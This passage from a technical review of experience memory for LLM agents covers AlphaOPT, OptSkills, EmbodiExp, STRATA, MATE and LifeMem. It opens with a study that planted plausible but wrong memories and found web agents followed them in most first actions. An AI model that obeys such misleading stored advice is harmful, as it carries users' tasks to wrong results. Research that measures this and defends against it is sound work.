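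A model that gives a single answer has one chance to reject a memory, but an agent that acts in steps could also stop following it later. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) studied this in *The Compliance Trap*, using agents that operate websites. They wrote short memories that gave either helpful advice or plausible but wrong advice for the task. On a selection of tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, five models followed the wrong advice in their first action 63% to 72% of the time, according to an LLM judge.

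Memory had already changed a Qwen model's outcome on each of these tasks, and this selection could exaggerate the effects. Chen and colleagues therefore built 231 more tasks without selecting them this way. Their benchmark is also called MemTrapBench, but it is unrelated to the one by Wang and colleagues. The changes below are in percentage points and were measured with the memory visible at every step.

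| Model | Success without memory | Helpful memory | Wrong advice | Memory from another task on the same site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | +25.5 | −9.5 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | +29.9 | −10.8 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | +30.7 | −21.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.9% | +29.4 | −26.0 | −1.7 |

Memories from other tasks did little harm, presumably because they contained nothing the agent could act on. The harmful memories were those that fitted the page well enough to follow. When a conspicuous wrong option appeared next to the correct one, wrong advice reduced the scores of three of the four models to zero.

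Chen and colleagues emphasise that stronger agents lose more when given wrong advice, mostly because they start with higher success rates. Wrong advice left the first three models with a success rate of 1.3% and Gemini-3-Flash with 6.9%, so Gemini's rate fell by the most percentage points but by the smallest proportion. Still, the stronger models were not much better at rejecting the advice.

The two Qwen models also rarely recovered after wrong advice diverted them on WebArena, returning to the path they would have taken without memory in only 7% to 15% of cases. For Qwen3.5-27B, seeing the advice at every step was worse than seeing it once at the start. Moving the memory from the system prompt to the end of each page description made almost no difference. Position mattered in the tests by Xu and colleagues, but they varied the position of the correction.

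A warning to verify the memory before acting reduced the damage from wrong advice by 17.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B, but it also reduced the gain from helpful advice by 11.0 points. If a share $q$ of retrieved memories is wrong and the rest are helpful, the warning pays off when

$$17.2\,q > 11.0\,(1-q)$$

that is, when more than about 39% of the memories are wrong. For a more reliable library, general suspicion would cost more than it saved.

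Chen and colleagues had better results when the agent first tried each task without memory and received helpful advice only after a failure. On WebArena, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 50.6% of the selected tasks this way, compared with 41.6% when it always had the advice and 40.3% without it. With this method, bad memories cannot affect tasks that the agent can solve alone. But the method needs a reliable signal of failure, and the agents in *Experience Rot* almost always reported success.

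## Refining conditions with evidence from many tasks

Chen and colleagues recommend trying a task without memory first, which requires a reliable signal of failure. Optimisation problems with known answers provide that signal, and in AlphaOPT, Kong and colleagues use it to repair the library of insights. The system identifies which tasks an insight helped with, which it hindered and which should have received it but didn't, then rewrites the condition for applying the insight accordingly.

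Like many other systems, AlphaOPT initially draws each insight from a single failure. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that such an insight can become "a plausible but unproven durable rule". AlphaOPT differs from the other systems in what it does with the insight afterwards.

### From a written problem to solver code

AlphaOPT receives a problem in ordinary language. A model first writes a mathematical formulation, which defines the decision variables, the objective and the constraints. It then writes a Python program that passes the formulation to Gurobi, a commercial solver. For the earlier packing problem, with a weight limit of 9 and a volume limit of 5, a correct formulation is

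$$\begin{aligned}
\max\quad & 10x_A + 9x_B + 8x_C\\
\text{subject to}\quad & 5x_A + 4x_B + 4x_C \le 9\\
& 5x_A + 2x_B + 3x_C \le 5\\
& x_A, x_B, x_C \in \{0,1\}
\end{aligned}$$

where each variable is 1 if the item goes in the bag and 0 if it doesn't. The solver returns 17. Without the second constraint it returns 19, so a comparison with the known answer exposes the mistake.

When a program does not produce the known answer during training, the model revises it, given its failed attempts and the solver's feedback. The first program that produces the answer becomes the reference solution, so AlphaOPT can learn from datasets that contain answers but no worked solutions.

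A program can give the right answer even when its formulation is wrong. For example, a formulation that omits the volume limit still gives the right answer whenever that limit doesn't affect the best choice. The prompt forbids the model to invent data or assumptions to match the answer, but a model can still leave out a constraint by accident. Kong and colleagues consider a program that reaches the known optimum very likely to be valid, and accept the remaining risk.

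### How an insight enters the library

The model compares the failed formulation with the reference program and writes one or more insights, each in four parts. An insight for simple packing problems might look like this (the example is invented):

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Packaging, knapsack constraints |
| Condition | Applies when the problem asks for a choice of items under one capacity, for example when it mentions a weight limit |
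| Explanation | Use a yes-or-no variable for each item and one constraint for the total weight; a common mistake is to allow fractions of items |
| Example | Wrong: each variable lies between 0 and 1. Correct: each variable is 0 or 1 |

The taxonomy is a set of labels for finding the insight. Under the instructions, the condition must describe a situation without giving advice. AlphaOPT can therefore change when an insight applies without changing the advice it gives.

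The insight must pass two checks before it enters the library. First, the system adds the insight to a copy of the library and tests whether the search finds it for the task that produced it. Second, the model attempts that task again with the new insight and any others the search returns, and must reach the correct answer. If the insight fails either check, the model can rewrite it a limited number of times.

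These checks keep out insights that the agent would never find, or that don't help even on their own source task. They can't detect over-generalisation, because they use only the source task. A condition that admitted every optimisation problem would pass both if the advice worked on the source task. The system also merges duplicate insights and tests each merged insight on all its associated tasks.

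### Retrieval by condition

When a new task arrives, a model searches the library in two steps. It first reads the labels, each with its own short condition, and picks those that might be relevant. The library in an earlier version of the paper had 38 narrow labels grouped under 14 broader ones. For example, the label "Knapsack Constraints" covers problems where the selected items use up a single capacity, such as weight, volume or budget.

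In the second step, the model reads the full condition of every insight under the chosen labels and keeps only the insights that clearly apply. It is instructed to reject an insight if the problem matches one of the exclusions, and to return an empty list if nothing fits. A similarity search that always returns the top few records will return them even when none apply.

A model that reads an insight's conditions can also use exclusions. If an insight gains the clause "does not apply to problems with several capacities", the model can reject it for a problem with two capacity limits. An embedding search might rank the insight higher for that problem than before, because the two texts now have more in common.

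The model can still miss a good insight at the first step. If it doesn't choose the insight's label, it never reads the condition, however accurate.

### Sorting the tasks

After a first pass over the training tasks, AlphaOPT repeatedly solves them with the library and diagnoses what went wrong. A model compares each failed formulation with the reference program, lists the mistakes and traces them to the library. For each insight it collects three groups of tasks:

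- **Positive tasks:** the insight was right for the task, and the model used it to get part of the formulation right.
- **Negative tasks:** the insight was wrong for the task, and it either caused a mistake or could have caused one.
- **Unretrieved tasks:** the search did not return the insight, although it would have corrected one of the mistakes.

In the notation of the first section, positive tasks are in both *C* and *A*, negative tasks are only in *C*, and unretrieved tasks are only in *A*.

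The diagnosis has two further labels, one for correct advice that the model did not follow and one for advice that was irrelevant to the task. These cases need their own labels because adding a condition can't fix them. If the model did not follow correct advice, a narrower condition would only make that advice harder to find.

The sorting relies on a model's judgement about cause and effect. The diagnostic prompt doesn't require a second attempt without the insight to check whether the mistake disappears. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test when they deleted a single workflow from their WebShop memory. The negative group can also include tasks on which the model read bad advice and didn't follow it. Including these tasks can reveal a faulty condition before it does damage, but it means the number of negative tasks is not a count of failures.

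### Choosing a new condition

A model then turns the negative tasks into exclusions and the unretrieved tasks into additional triggers. The prompt requires it to keep the existing condition word for word and add two paragraphs, one on further cases where the insight applies and one on cases where it doesn't. Keeping the old text guards against the gradual loss of conditions that Zhang and colleagues observed.

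The model writes several candidates, each with a different strategy. One might use a single broad rule and another a list of alternative triggers. A third might require two cues to occur together. The system puts each candidate in place of the old condition, repeats the search for all the tasks associated with the insight, and calculates

$$p = \frac{\text{kept positives} + \text{corrected negatives} + \text{recovered unretrieved}}{\text{all associated tasks}}$$

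A kept positive is a positive task for which the search still returns the insight. A corrected negative is a negative task for which it no longer does. A recovered task is one that the search used to miss. AlphaOPT accepts only candidates that raise *p* and keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose the packing insight has six positive tasks, three negative tasks that have a second limit, and three unretrieved tasks that describe a single limit in unfamiliar words.

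| Condition | Kept positives | Corrected negatives | Recovered unretrieved | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Original with an exclusion for several limits | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| The same exclusion and a new trigger | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

The last condition is still the best, even though one task that the insight used to help no longer receives it. This can happen even when the original text is kept, because the model evaluates the condition as a whole and may treat the additions as limits on the original.

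Refinement is the most expensive part of training, because the model reads each insight with all its associated tasks. Kong and colleagues put the total cost at about $0.10 per training task and report that the cycle of diagnosis and refinement typically settles within five rounds. They suggest refining only insights whose failure rate exceeds a threshold.

### Three revised conditions

Kong and colleagues publish three examples of conditions before and after refinement. One is for Insight 10, the rule about selecting items under a single capacity. Refinement widened its condition to include problems that minimise the use of a single resource, such as time or space, and narrowed it to exclude problems with several capacities.

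Insight 133 concerns the maximum flow through a network, such as the most water that a set of pipes can carry from one place to another. Its refined condition requires exactly one source and one destination, and excludes problems in which one source supplies many places. Those problems need different constraints, even if their text also describes pipes and capacities.

Insight 43 is about balance, for example that the goods entering a warehouse must equal those leaving it plus any that stay there. Its new condition excludes problems that mainly concern fixed proportions, quality requirements or allocations decided in advance. The condition also includes new keywords, such as "capacity constraints" and "balancing production". These are less reliable than the exclusions, because a packing problem can mention capacity constraints without involving any flow. The model reading the condition may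 be able to ignore a misleading keyword, but the keyword doesn't identify the feature the advice depends on.

According to Kong and colleagues, the revisions reduced the numbers of negative and unretrieved tasks while keeping most of the positive ones. AlphaOPT's refinement step edits only an insight's condition, not its advice. Excluding two-limit problems from Insight 10 therefore prevents it from misleading the model there, but the model still needs another insight, or its own knowledge, to formulate the second limit. An alternative would be to rewrite the advice as "add one constraint for every limit that the problem states", which would enlarge *A* instead of shrinking *C*.

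### What the score leaves out

The score *p* measures whether the search returns an insight for the right tasks, which is different from whether the model solves them. Let *h* be the average gain in success when a negative task stops receiving the insight, *u* the gain when an unretrieved task starts receiving it, and *g* the loss when a positive task stops receiving it. A new condition that corrects *c* negative tasks, recovers *r* unretrieved ones and loses *l* positive ones changes the expected number of solved tasks by

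$$\Delta S = hc + ur - gl$$

The score gives all three kinds of task the same weight, so it ranks conditions by their effect on success only if *h*, *u* and *g* are equal. In the packing example, the exclusion alone gains 3*h*, while the winning condition gains 3*h* + 2*u* − *g*. If the positive task can't be solved without the insight (*g* = 1) and the insight helps on half of the recovered tasks (*u* = 0.5), the two conditions are equally good. If the insight instead helps on fewer than half, the winning condition is worse than the exclusion alone.

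Kong and colleagues ran the test problems with and without the library of insights and excluded those that the model solved both times. On the remaining problems, about half of the retrieved insights prevented a mistake, which is a realistic rate to expect. A small share introduced a mistake, and the others matched the task correctly but did not help the model fix its error.

A second weakness is that *p* counts only tasks already associated with the insight, so it doesn't fall when a wider condition also admits unrelated tasks. In the extreme case, a condition that admitted every optimisation problem except the three negative ones would keep all the positives, correct all the negatives, recover all the unretrieved tasks and score a perfect 1.0. The next round of diagnosis can detect some of these errors, because newly misled tasks become negative tasks. The system would detect them earlier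 if the score included a sample of tasks for which the search correctly doesn't retrieve the insight.

AlphaOPT also tests each new condition on the tasks that suggested it. If all three negative packing tasks had a volume limit, a model might exclude any problem that mentions volume. This would correct all three, but the insight would still mislead the agent on a problem with limits on weight and cost. It would also no longer be available for a problem whose only limit is volume. Holding back some of the associated tasks for testing would expose this kind of error. Kong and colleagues test the finished library on new problems, but the overall result doesn't show which conditions fit only the training tasks that suggested them.

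### Results with GPT-4o

The main experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a library built from 452 training problems. Kong and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks that supplied no training problems. LogiOR has 92 logistics problems, many of them about routing or scheduling, and OptiBench has 403 problems of various kinds. AlphaOPT solved 56.0% of LogiOR and 93.5% of OptiBench, which is 9.1 and 8.2 percentage points more than the strongest rival on each. (No whole number of LogiOR's 92 problems makes 56.0%, so the figure may be an average of several runs.)

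An earlier version of the paper, with lower scores for AlphaOPT, shows who the rivals were. Scores are in per cent.

| Method | LogiOR | OptiBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 46.7 | 72.7 |
| Reflexion | 43.5 | 76.9 |
| OptiMUS (prompts and tools written for optimisation) | 17.4 | 74.7 |
| ORThought (expert guidance in the prompt) | 44.6 | 84.4 |
| ORLM (retrained 8-billion-parameter model) | 19.6 | 78.2 |
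| LLMOPT (retrained 14-billion-parameter model) | 40.2 | 66.4 |
| AlphaOPT | 51.1 | 91.8 |
| AlphaOPT, trained on answers alone | 50.0 | 92.1 |

On LogiOR, AlphaOPT solved only four more problems than the next best system, the plain model (47 against 43). Its lead was much larger on OptiBench, where it solved 30 more problems than ORThought. The two retrained systems use much smaller models than GPT-4o, so their low scores don't show that retraining generalises worse than a library. Reference programs made almost no difference (last row), which supports the claim that answers are enough for training.

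Kong and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributes. In the earlier version, removing self-debugging, in which the model corrects its program after an error, caused the largest loss. The number of LogiOR problems solved fell from 47 to 33. The model solved 43 without the labels, when it had to check every condition directly, and 42 without the worked examples in the insights.

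In the revised paper, accuracy on held-out problems from NLP4LP, one of the training datasets, was 87.7% with refinement and 82.2% without. The published table gives the drop as 4.1 points, but the two scores differ by 5.5, or four of the 73 test problems. Using an embedding search instead of having the model read the conditions lowered accuracy by 4.9 and 5.4 points in the two comparisons the paper describes, and removing some other parts of the system lowered it more. These results favour refined conditions and condition-based retrieval, but the effects are modest.

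Refinement did not eliminate over-generalisation. The worst insights in the comparison with and without the library were about facilities that can be open or closed. To model such a choice, a formulation can use the constraint

$$x \le M y$$

where *x* is the amount shipped from a facility, *y* is 1 if the facility is open and 0 if it is closed, and *M* is a large number. When *y* is 0, nothing can leave the facility. Insights that recommend this "Big-M" constraint for facilities had a failure rate of 70%, because the model also applied them to problems in which nothing opens or closes. The extra constraint is then redundant at best, and if *M* is too small it rules out valid solutions. The 70% excludes problems that the model solved both with and without the library, so it overstates how often the advice does harm in ordinary use. Insights about setting explicit bounds on variables were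 usually helpful, but sometimes led the model to add an upper limit that the problem did not contain.

Other failures occurred because the library lacked relevant advice, so changing the conditions could not fix them. The library consists mostly of advice for static linear problems and doesn't cover the ways many LogiOR problems combine capacity, timing and flow.

### A test by another group

In *OPTSKILLS*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AlphaOPT's library from scratch with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 300 training problems they chose themselves. AlphaOPT solved 58.6% of all problems across five benchmarks, compared with 49.5% for the model alone. Over three runs, AlphaOPT averaged 59.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

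We can't attribute the whole difference to the library, because AlphaOPT could retry after a program crashed and the model alone could not. A third agent in the study had no stored experience but could run code and revise its answer over as many as 12 turns. It beat AlphaOPT on four of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model alone | AlphaOPT | Code-running agent without stored experience |
|---|---|---|---|
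| OptiBench | 62.6% | 70.3% | 73.2% |
| Mamo.C | 27.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| OptMATH | 40.4% | 36.8% | 54.2% |
| IndustryOR | 30.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| ComplexOR | 55.6% | 61.1% | 66.7% |

AlphaOPT averaged 44.0% on OptMATH over three runs, above the model alone, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The apparent negative transfer on this benchmark, the one most closely related to the training problems, may therefore be due to variation between runs. The OptiBench scores are much lower than those of Kong and colleagues because the two groups used different versions of the benchmark.

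This result and the one for self-debugging suggest that current models gain at least as much from running and correcting their code as from a library of modelling advice. The two approaches can be combined, and debugging alone won't reveal a missing constraint if the program runs without an error.

### Advice that is too general to be wrong

Kong and colleagues also list 13 insights that ExpeL produced on optimisation tasks. They are generic advice that is rarely wrong but seldom useful. An invented example is "define all variables clearly before writing the constraints". For such an insight, *C* and *A* both contain almost every optimisation problem, so over-generalisation hardly occurs. But a capable model already defines its variables, and the advice contains nothing about the volume limit.

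A low rate of misleading advice is therefore a poor measure of a library by itself, because a system can achieve it by making every insight vaguer. Some of the lessons in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues became vaguer in this way. The insights also have to change the outcome of some tasks. Specific modelling advice can do this, but it needs an accurate statement of when it applies, as the Big-M insights show.

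ExpeL has no step for supplying the condition under which an insight applies. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes it as retrieving insights by their similarity to the current task. ExpeL's votes can remove insights that contradict one another, but Kong and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the remaining ones correct.

Kim and colleagues found that general advice did help coding agents, mostly by encouraging habits such as testing each change. The difference may arise because a coding agent takes many steps and can forget to test at any of them, while errors in optimisation tend to lie in particular constraints.

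### The convergence argument

Kong and colleagues support their method with a mathematical argument. They give each library the value

$$F = R - \lambda K$$

Here *R* is the library's average reward on training tasks, *K* is a measure of its complexity, such as the number of insights, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the complexity penalty. The argument's first assumption is that every change the system accepts raises *F*, either because a refinement improves the reward without adding complexity or because a merger reduces complexity without lowering the reward. The second is that the system eventually finds any available improvement.

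If the number of possible libraries is finite, *F* can rise only a finite number of times. The process must therefore stop at a library that no single permitted change would improve. This is a local optimum, so a very different library could still be better. A second proof covers infinite sets of libraries under additional conditions.

The argument depends mostly on the first assumption, which AlphaOPT doesn't guarantee. The system accepts a new condition when *p* rises, but *p* can rise while the number of solved tasks falls, as in the packing example when *u* is below 0.5. A condition can also admit unrelated training tasks that lower the average reward without affecting *p*.

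The proof also assumes that training and test tasks come from the same distribution, so it gives no reason to expect good results on LogiOR or OptiBench, where the evidence is purely experimental. Even if the distributions were identical, the system would have only a few hundred problems to learn from, and a library that is optimal for those could be worse on the next few hundred. Kong and colleagues present the argument "not as a strict theorem but as a principled justification" for the design.

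### Other ways to pool evidence

*Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (2025) comes closest to AlphaOPT's refinement. Its system stores procedures with preconditions and records the situations in which each one succeeded or failed. A model compares the two groups and updates the preconditions $\Psi$:

$$\Psi \leftarrow \Psi \cup \Delta\Psi^{+} \cup \{\neg\psi \mid \psi \in \Delta\Psi^{-}\}$$

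Here $\Delta\Psi^{+}$ and $\Delta\Psi^{-}$ contain the features that distinguish the successes and the failures, respectively. If a packing procedure succeeds with one limit and fails with two, the update adds "there is no second limit" to its preconditions. The system can also correct the procedure's actions, or split the procedure into variants when it finds distinct ways to do the task. A variant for two limits could handle the problems that the original procedure now excludes.

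If all of a procedure's preconditions must hold, adding one can only narrow the range of tasks it applies to. The method can therefore reduce over-generalisation but not under-generalisation. Its evidence also tends to miss under-generalisation, because there is no record of success or failure on tasks where the agent never tries the procedure. AlphaOPT finds such tasks by searching the library again after a failure, using a reference solution to identify what was missing.

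Some systems pool outcomes from many tasks without revising the rules' conditions. The question-answering system in *Experience as a Compass* (Li and Ramakrishnan, 2026) uses several cooperating agents and a library of insights. Each insight is stored with a question type and a success rate, which the system uses to rank insights and remove weak ones. A single success rate can hide a consistent failure. If nine out of ten packing problems have one limit, a rule that works only on those nine has a 90% success rate, so it also ranks highly for the tenth, where it always fails.

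*RIMRULE* (2026) describes a system that draws rules for tool use from individual failures and then selects among all the candidate rules at once. It selects them by minimum description length, which favours short sets of rules that account for the data well. Because the system writes each candidate rule independently, the order of the tasks can't distort the rules, as it can with the sequential updates that Zhang and colleagues studied.

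*CONTRAMEM* (2026) instead pools evidence from several agents that attempt the same task. Comparing their attempts can show which action made the difference between success and failure, but not which other tasks that action would be wrong for.

*EvoBelief* (2026) counts a rule about how the environment behaves as validated only after independent evidence from at least two tasks. Early in a sequence of 134 ALFWorld tasks, the agent learned that it needs an empty hand to pick something up, and it used this rule in every later type of task. When a new type also required cleaning, heating or cooling, the agent validated the additional rule within a few tasks.

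Two tasks are enough here because the rules describe the simulator, which works the same way in every task. A rule about strategy needs more varied evidence, because an agent that only saw tasks about placing objects would never discover the exception for objects that need washing.

OptSkills, a system by Yang and colleagues, pools evidence from structurally similar problems before it writes any advice. A model first reduces each problem to its variables, constraints and objective, removing the story around them. The system then groups problems whose reduced descriptions are similar and writes one skill per group from both successful and failed attempts. A skill is longer than an AlphaOPT insight and includes a complete workflow and a list of common errors.

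The comparison below uses the code-running agent from the earlier test. Each average is the unweighted mean of the published scores on the five benchmarks.

| What the agent can consult | Number of skills | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 56.2% |
| Skills from single problems | 129 | 56.9% |
| Skills from groups with a similar structure | 46 | 60.4% |
| The same library after 150 more problems | 56 | 62.0% |

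Skills written from single problems raised average success by less than a point and lowered it on OptiBench and IndustryOR. The agent never used 81 of these 129 skills, compared with 7 of the 46 written from groups of problems. Grouping problems therefore improved the advice and left the agent fewer near-duplicates to choose from, but the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

One of the most useful skills covered production planning with fixed costs, which involves on-off decisions and Big-M constraints. The agent solved five more of 45 problems with this skill than without it. In AlphaOPT, the same technique had a 70% failure rate for facilities. The studies used different models and problems, but the contrast suggests that the technique is sound and that the difficulty is recognising when to use it.

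OptSkills sets the range of problems a skill applies to when it first groups the problems. New attempts can improve the skill's workflow and add to its list of errors, but they don't change that range, so much depends on the initial grouping. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may miss a key constraint when it reduces a problem to its structure. If it missed the volume limit in a packing problem with two limits, the problem would join the one-limit group and the agent would receive the wrong skill for it.

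## Checking whether a lesson applies before using it

AlphaOPT checks an insight's condition against the text of a problem, which stays the same while the model works on it. When an agent acts in a kitchen or on a website, each action can change which lessons apply. Advice on washing a bowl is useful only while the agent has the bowl and the bowl is still dirty. Four systems described in autumn 2026 try to keep agents from acting on experience that doesn't fit the situation. EmbodiExp checks requirements, STRATA adds warnings, MATE repairs outdated actions, and LifeMem keeps unrelated experience apart.

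### Requirements and outcomes

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiExp*, built a library for simulated robots that see through a camera and choose actions such as picking up an object. A model cuts each past trajectory into attempts at single subgoals and writes entries with four fields. The model then reviews each entry and keeps only those that the record supports. An entry about washing might look like this (the example is invented):

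| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subgoal | Clean the bowl |
| Requires | The agent is holding the bowl and is at the sink |
| Policy | Use the cleaning command before leaving the sink |
| Produces | The bowl is clean |

Failed trajectories also supply entries, because an agent may wash a bowl correctly and then fail at something else. If the record shows that a particular action failed, the entry can list it as an action to avoid under the same conditions. Adding failed trajectories raised success on one benchmark from 62.7% to 68.0%.

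During a new task, the model keeps a list of facts that its observations support, such as what it is holding, and names the next subgoal. An embedding search returns the three entries with the most similar subgoals. The model marks each of their requirements as supported, contradicted or unknown. If $S$ is the current list of facts, $R$ an entry's requirements and $P$ its outcome, the agent may use the entry only if

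$$S \models R \quad\text{and}\quad S \not\models P$$

An entry passes only if the facts support every requirement and do not already establish the outcome. The agent uses the highest-ranked entry that passes. If none does, it acts without guidance.

If the agent can't tell whether a requirement is met, it treats it as unmet, so it will sometimes reject advice that would have helped. But it repeats the search and the check at each planning step, so it can use the entry later if new observations show that the requirement is met.

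After the agent acts, the model checks whether the new observations support the expected outcome, much as the agents in *Experience Rot* read back their results. Issuing the cleaning command doesn't count as evidence that the bowl is clean. A verified outcome can then satisfy the requirements of another entry, even one from a different past task. In one episode, the agent recovered from failed attempts to pick up a hammer, verified that it was holding it, and then used an entry about placing objects, while the agent without stored experience kept repeating the invalid pickup.

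Gu and colleagues tested the system on two sets of 300 household tasks, EB-Habitat and EB-ALFRED, and on 250 tasks from VIGIL, which uses finer-grained controls. Success rates are in per cent.

| Benchmark | No stored experience | Best rival memory system | EmbodiExp |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-Habitat | 50.0 | 58.0 | 68.0 |
| EB-ALFRED | 54.7 | 59.3 | 68.3 |
| VIGIL | 31.6 | 36.4 | 40.8 |

The library held experience from other tasks in the same benchmark and did not change during testing. In EB-Habitat and EB-ALFRED, test tasks could share rooms or task templates with the tasks the experience came from, so the gains may be smaller in unfamiliar settings.

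An ablation on EB-Habitat separates the two checks.

| What the agent does with retrieved entries | Success |
|---|---|
| Follows the most similar one | 58.3% |
| Also verifies outcomes | 56.7% |
| Checks requirements, without verifying outcomes | 64.3% |
| Does both | 68.0% |

Checking requirements helped the agent complete 18 more tasks out of 300. Verifying outcomes reduced the number completed by five when used alone, but increased it by 11 when the agent also checked requirements. Gu and colleagues suggest that verification is most useful when the agent has already selected a suitable entry. The agent that checks requirements can also fall back on the second or third result, so some of the 18-task gain may come from finding a better entry rather than rejecting a bad one.

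The full system solved 62 tasks that the agent without stored experience failed, but it failed eight that the other agent solved. Each agent attempted each task once, so chance may explain some of these differences. The checks can't detect a requirement that is missing from the entry. For example, if every bowl in the source attempts was already clean, an entry about placing bowls may not mention cleanliness.

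### Warnings about opposite goals

The system in *STRATA* targets a narrower mistake, in which an agent retrieves a procedure for the opposite of its goal. It stores experience as a graph with three layers, for single skills, whole workflows and general frameworks that cover several workflows. Each record has tags for its application, operation and object. The search scores a record by

$$s = 0.40\,c + 0.25\,i + 0.30\,J + 0.05\,\ell$$

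Here *c* is the embedding similarity between the task and the record's content, *i* the similarity between the task and the record's stated use, *J* the number of shared tags divided by the number of distinct tags, and $\ell$ the overlap in words. If no record reaches 0.35, the agent receives no memory.

Suppose the task is to cool tin until it solidifies, and a stored record explains how to heat tin until it melts. If each has one tag for the operation and one for the material, the task and the record share one of three distinct tags, so the tag term adds 0.10 to the score instead of the 0.30 for a full match. A record about cooling lead also shares one tag of three with the task, so the tags don't favour the right operation over the right material. If both embedding similarities are 0.8, the heating record scores at least 0.62, which is enough to pass the threshold.

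STRATA uses contrast edges to link records of opposite operations. When a search returns a heating record, the edge also brings in the cooling record, with a prominent "do not confuse" warning. A rule creates these edges from two pairs of opposites that the developers supply: heat and cool, and create and delete. The linked records can involve different objects, because a procedure for melting lead can mislead an agent that has to freeze tin.

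The table shows the effect with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The ScienceWorld figures are average scores, and the others are success rates in per cent.

| Memory | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 84.0 | 34.4 |
| STRATA without contrast edges | 78.7 | 89.5 | 43.8 |
| With edges placed by hand | 89.8 | 95.4 | 44.9 |
| With edges created by the rule | 96.7 | 98.6 | 45.6 |

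Without the edges, STRATA's memory was no better than having no memory on ScienceWorld. The edges made little difference on WebArena, where few operations have opposites and the final graph contained only two such edges. This pattern is consistent with the warnings having caused the gains elsewhere. But the ScienceWorld test had only 23 tasks, and its final graph held only four workflows, so the size of the gain there is uncertain.

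The worst harm *STRATA* reports occurred in another system, Hermes, an open-source agent framework with its own persistent memory. An agent without memory solved ScienceWorld's find-living tasks, which require finding a living thing. Hermes retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with an opposite goal, followed it word for word, and scored −100 with one DeepSeek model and −80 with the other. Neither of STRATA's two pairs of opposites obviously covers this case, so its rule might not have created the necessary warning.

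### Why concrete procedures are powerful and dangerous

*STRATA* uses the find-living case to illustrate a trade-off. A concrete procedure transfers strongly because an agent can execute it, but this also makes it dangerous. Abstract advice is safer but weaker because the agent still has to work out what to do.

Hermes's results support only the second half of the claim about concrete procedures. It scored below the memoryless agent on AppWorld as well as ScienceWorld, so its procedures did not transfer strongly there. Hermes is also a different agent framework, and the comparison has no run with its memory off, so memory may not be the only cause of its low scores.

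Hu and colleagues' ALFWorld results are better evidence for the trade-off. Raw trajectories clearly beat insights on cleaning tasks, but no longer did once the library also held placing tasks.

Contrast edges are meant to keep the benefit of concrete steps while removing the danger, but the dangerous steps stay in the prompt. In all three trap tasks, the search supplied both the warning and the experience for the correct goal. *STRATA* acknowledges that success still depends on the model following the warning, and tested this only with DeepSeek models. This dependence is a risk, because models in the medical cases of Wang and colleagues often failed to respect a limit in their context. EmbodiExp partly avoids it by leaving the guidance from rejected entries out of the prompt for choosing actions, though a model still has to judge the requirements correctly.

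Warnings may also make an agent too cautious. On ALFWorld's heating tasks, STRATA scored 96.7%, slightly below two other memory systems, and the paper suggests that the warnings may be responsible. On cleaning tasks it scored 93.6%, below every other memory system in the comparison, which the paper does not explain. The rule doesn't protect against a placing record that omits the washing step, because placing an object is not the opposite of cleaning it.

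### Repairing invalid actions

A concrete procedure can also fail because of a few lines. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* introduces MATE, a program that keeps the structure of a retrieved trajectory and repairs actions that the current environment no longer accepts. Its inputs are retrieved trajectories, a list of replacements for old commands, a description of the task type, and a length limit.

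MATE first removes old instructions that could compete with the current ones. It then extracts each action with what the agent observed before and after it. It replaces any action that exactly matches an entry in the list and leaves the others unchanged. For example, it might turn "put bowl on fridge" into "move bowl to fridge" if the simulator now requires "move". Finally, it writes the records in a form that suits the task and cuts them to length. None of these steps requires a language model.

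The main test used 134 ALFWorld tasks and a library recorded under an older set of commands. The table shows percentage success rates for Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters.

| Retrieved memory | Average tokens | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.4 | 87.3 |
| Raw trajectories | 15,401 | 20.1 | 69.4 |
| Raw trajectories, shortened | 2,004 | 23.1 | 80.6 |
| Full trajectories with repaired actions | 15,342 | 82.1 | 88.1 |
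| MATE | 1,617 | 81.3 | 93.3 |

Raw trajectories lowered the smaller model's success rate by 52 percentage points, and shortening them barely helped. Repairing 19 of 877 lines reversed the loss. When MATE did everything except replace the commands, the smaller model solved 51.5% of tasks, so the other steps removed only part of the harm. MATE's gain over no memory was statistically significant for the larger model but not for the smaller one.

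The observations around each action added little. A list of the actions alone took 290 tokens and gave success rates of 79.1% and 91.8%, not significantly different from MATE's.

So most of the damage in the main test came from a changed interface, as in *Experience Rot*, and not from differences in task structure. With trajectories recorded under the current commands, the smaller model solved 79.9% of ALFWorld tasks with raw trajectories and 76.9% with MATE. On ScienceWorld, the figures were 38.3% with raw trajectories, 36.9% with MATE and 25.5% without memory. Shortening trajectories can also remove links between distant steps. On TravelPlanner, where an agent must plan a trip within a budget, the larger model passed up to 11.3% of tasks with full trajectories and 6.4% with MATE.

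MATE can only use replacements from its list, and it doesn't check whether a record suits the task. It shows the observation that came before each action, and the agent has to judge whether the same situation holds. Repairing a command could even make an unsuitable record more harmful, because the command may then carry out the wrong plan instead of failing visibly.

### Keeping unrelated experience apart

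*LifeMem* sorts stored trajectories into groups to try to prevent bad matches. When a new trajectory arrives, the system finds the four most similar stored ones and looks up their groups. A model then adds the trajectory to one of these groups or starts a new one, based on the skills the task requires. The model also writes three to five general rules for each group.

To keep groups from becoming too broad, the system measures how closely the embeddings in a group agree. With each embedding $x_i$ scaled to length 1, the measure for *n* trajectories is

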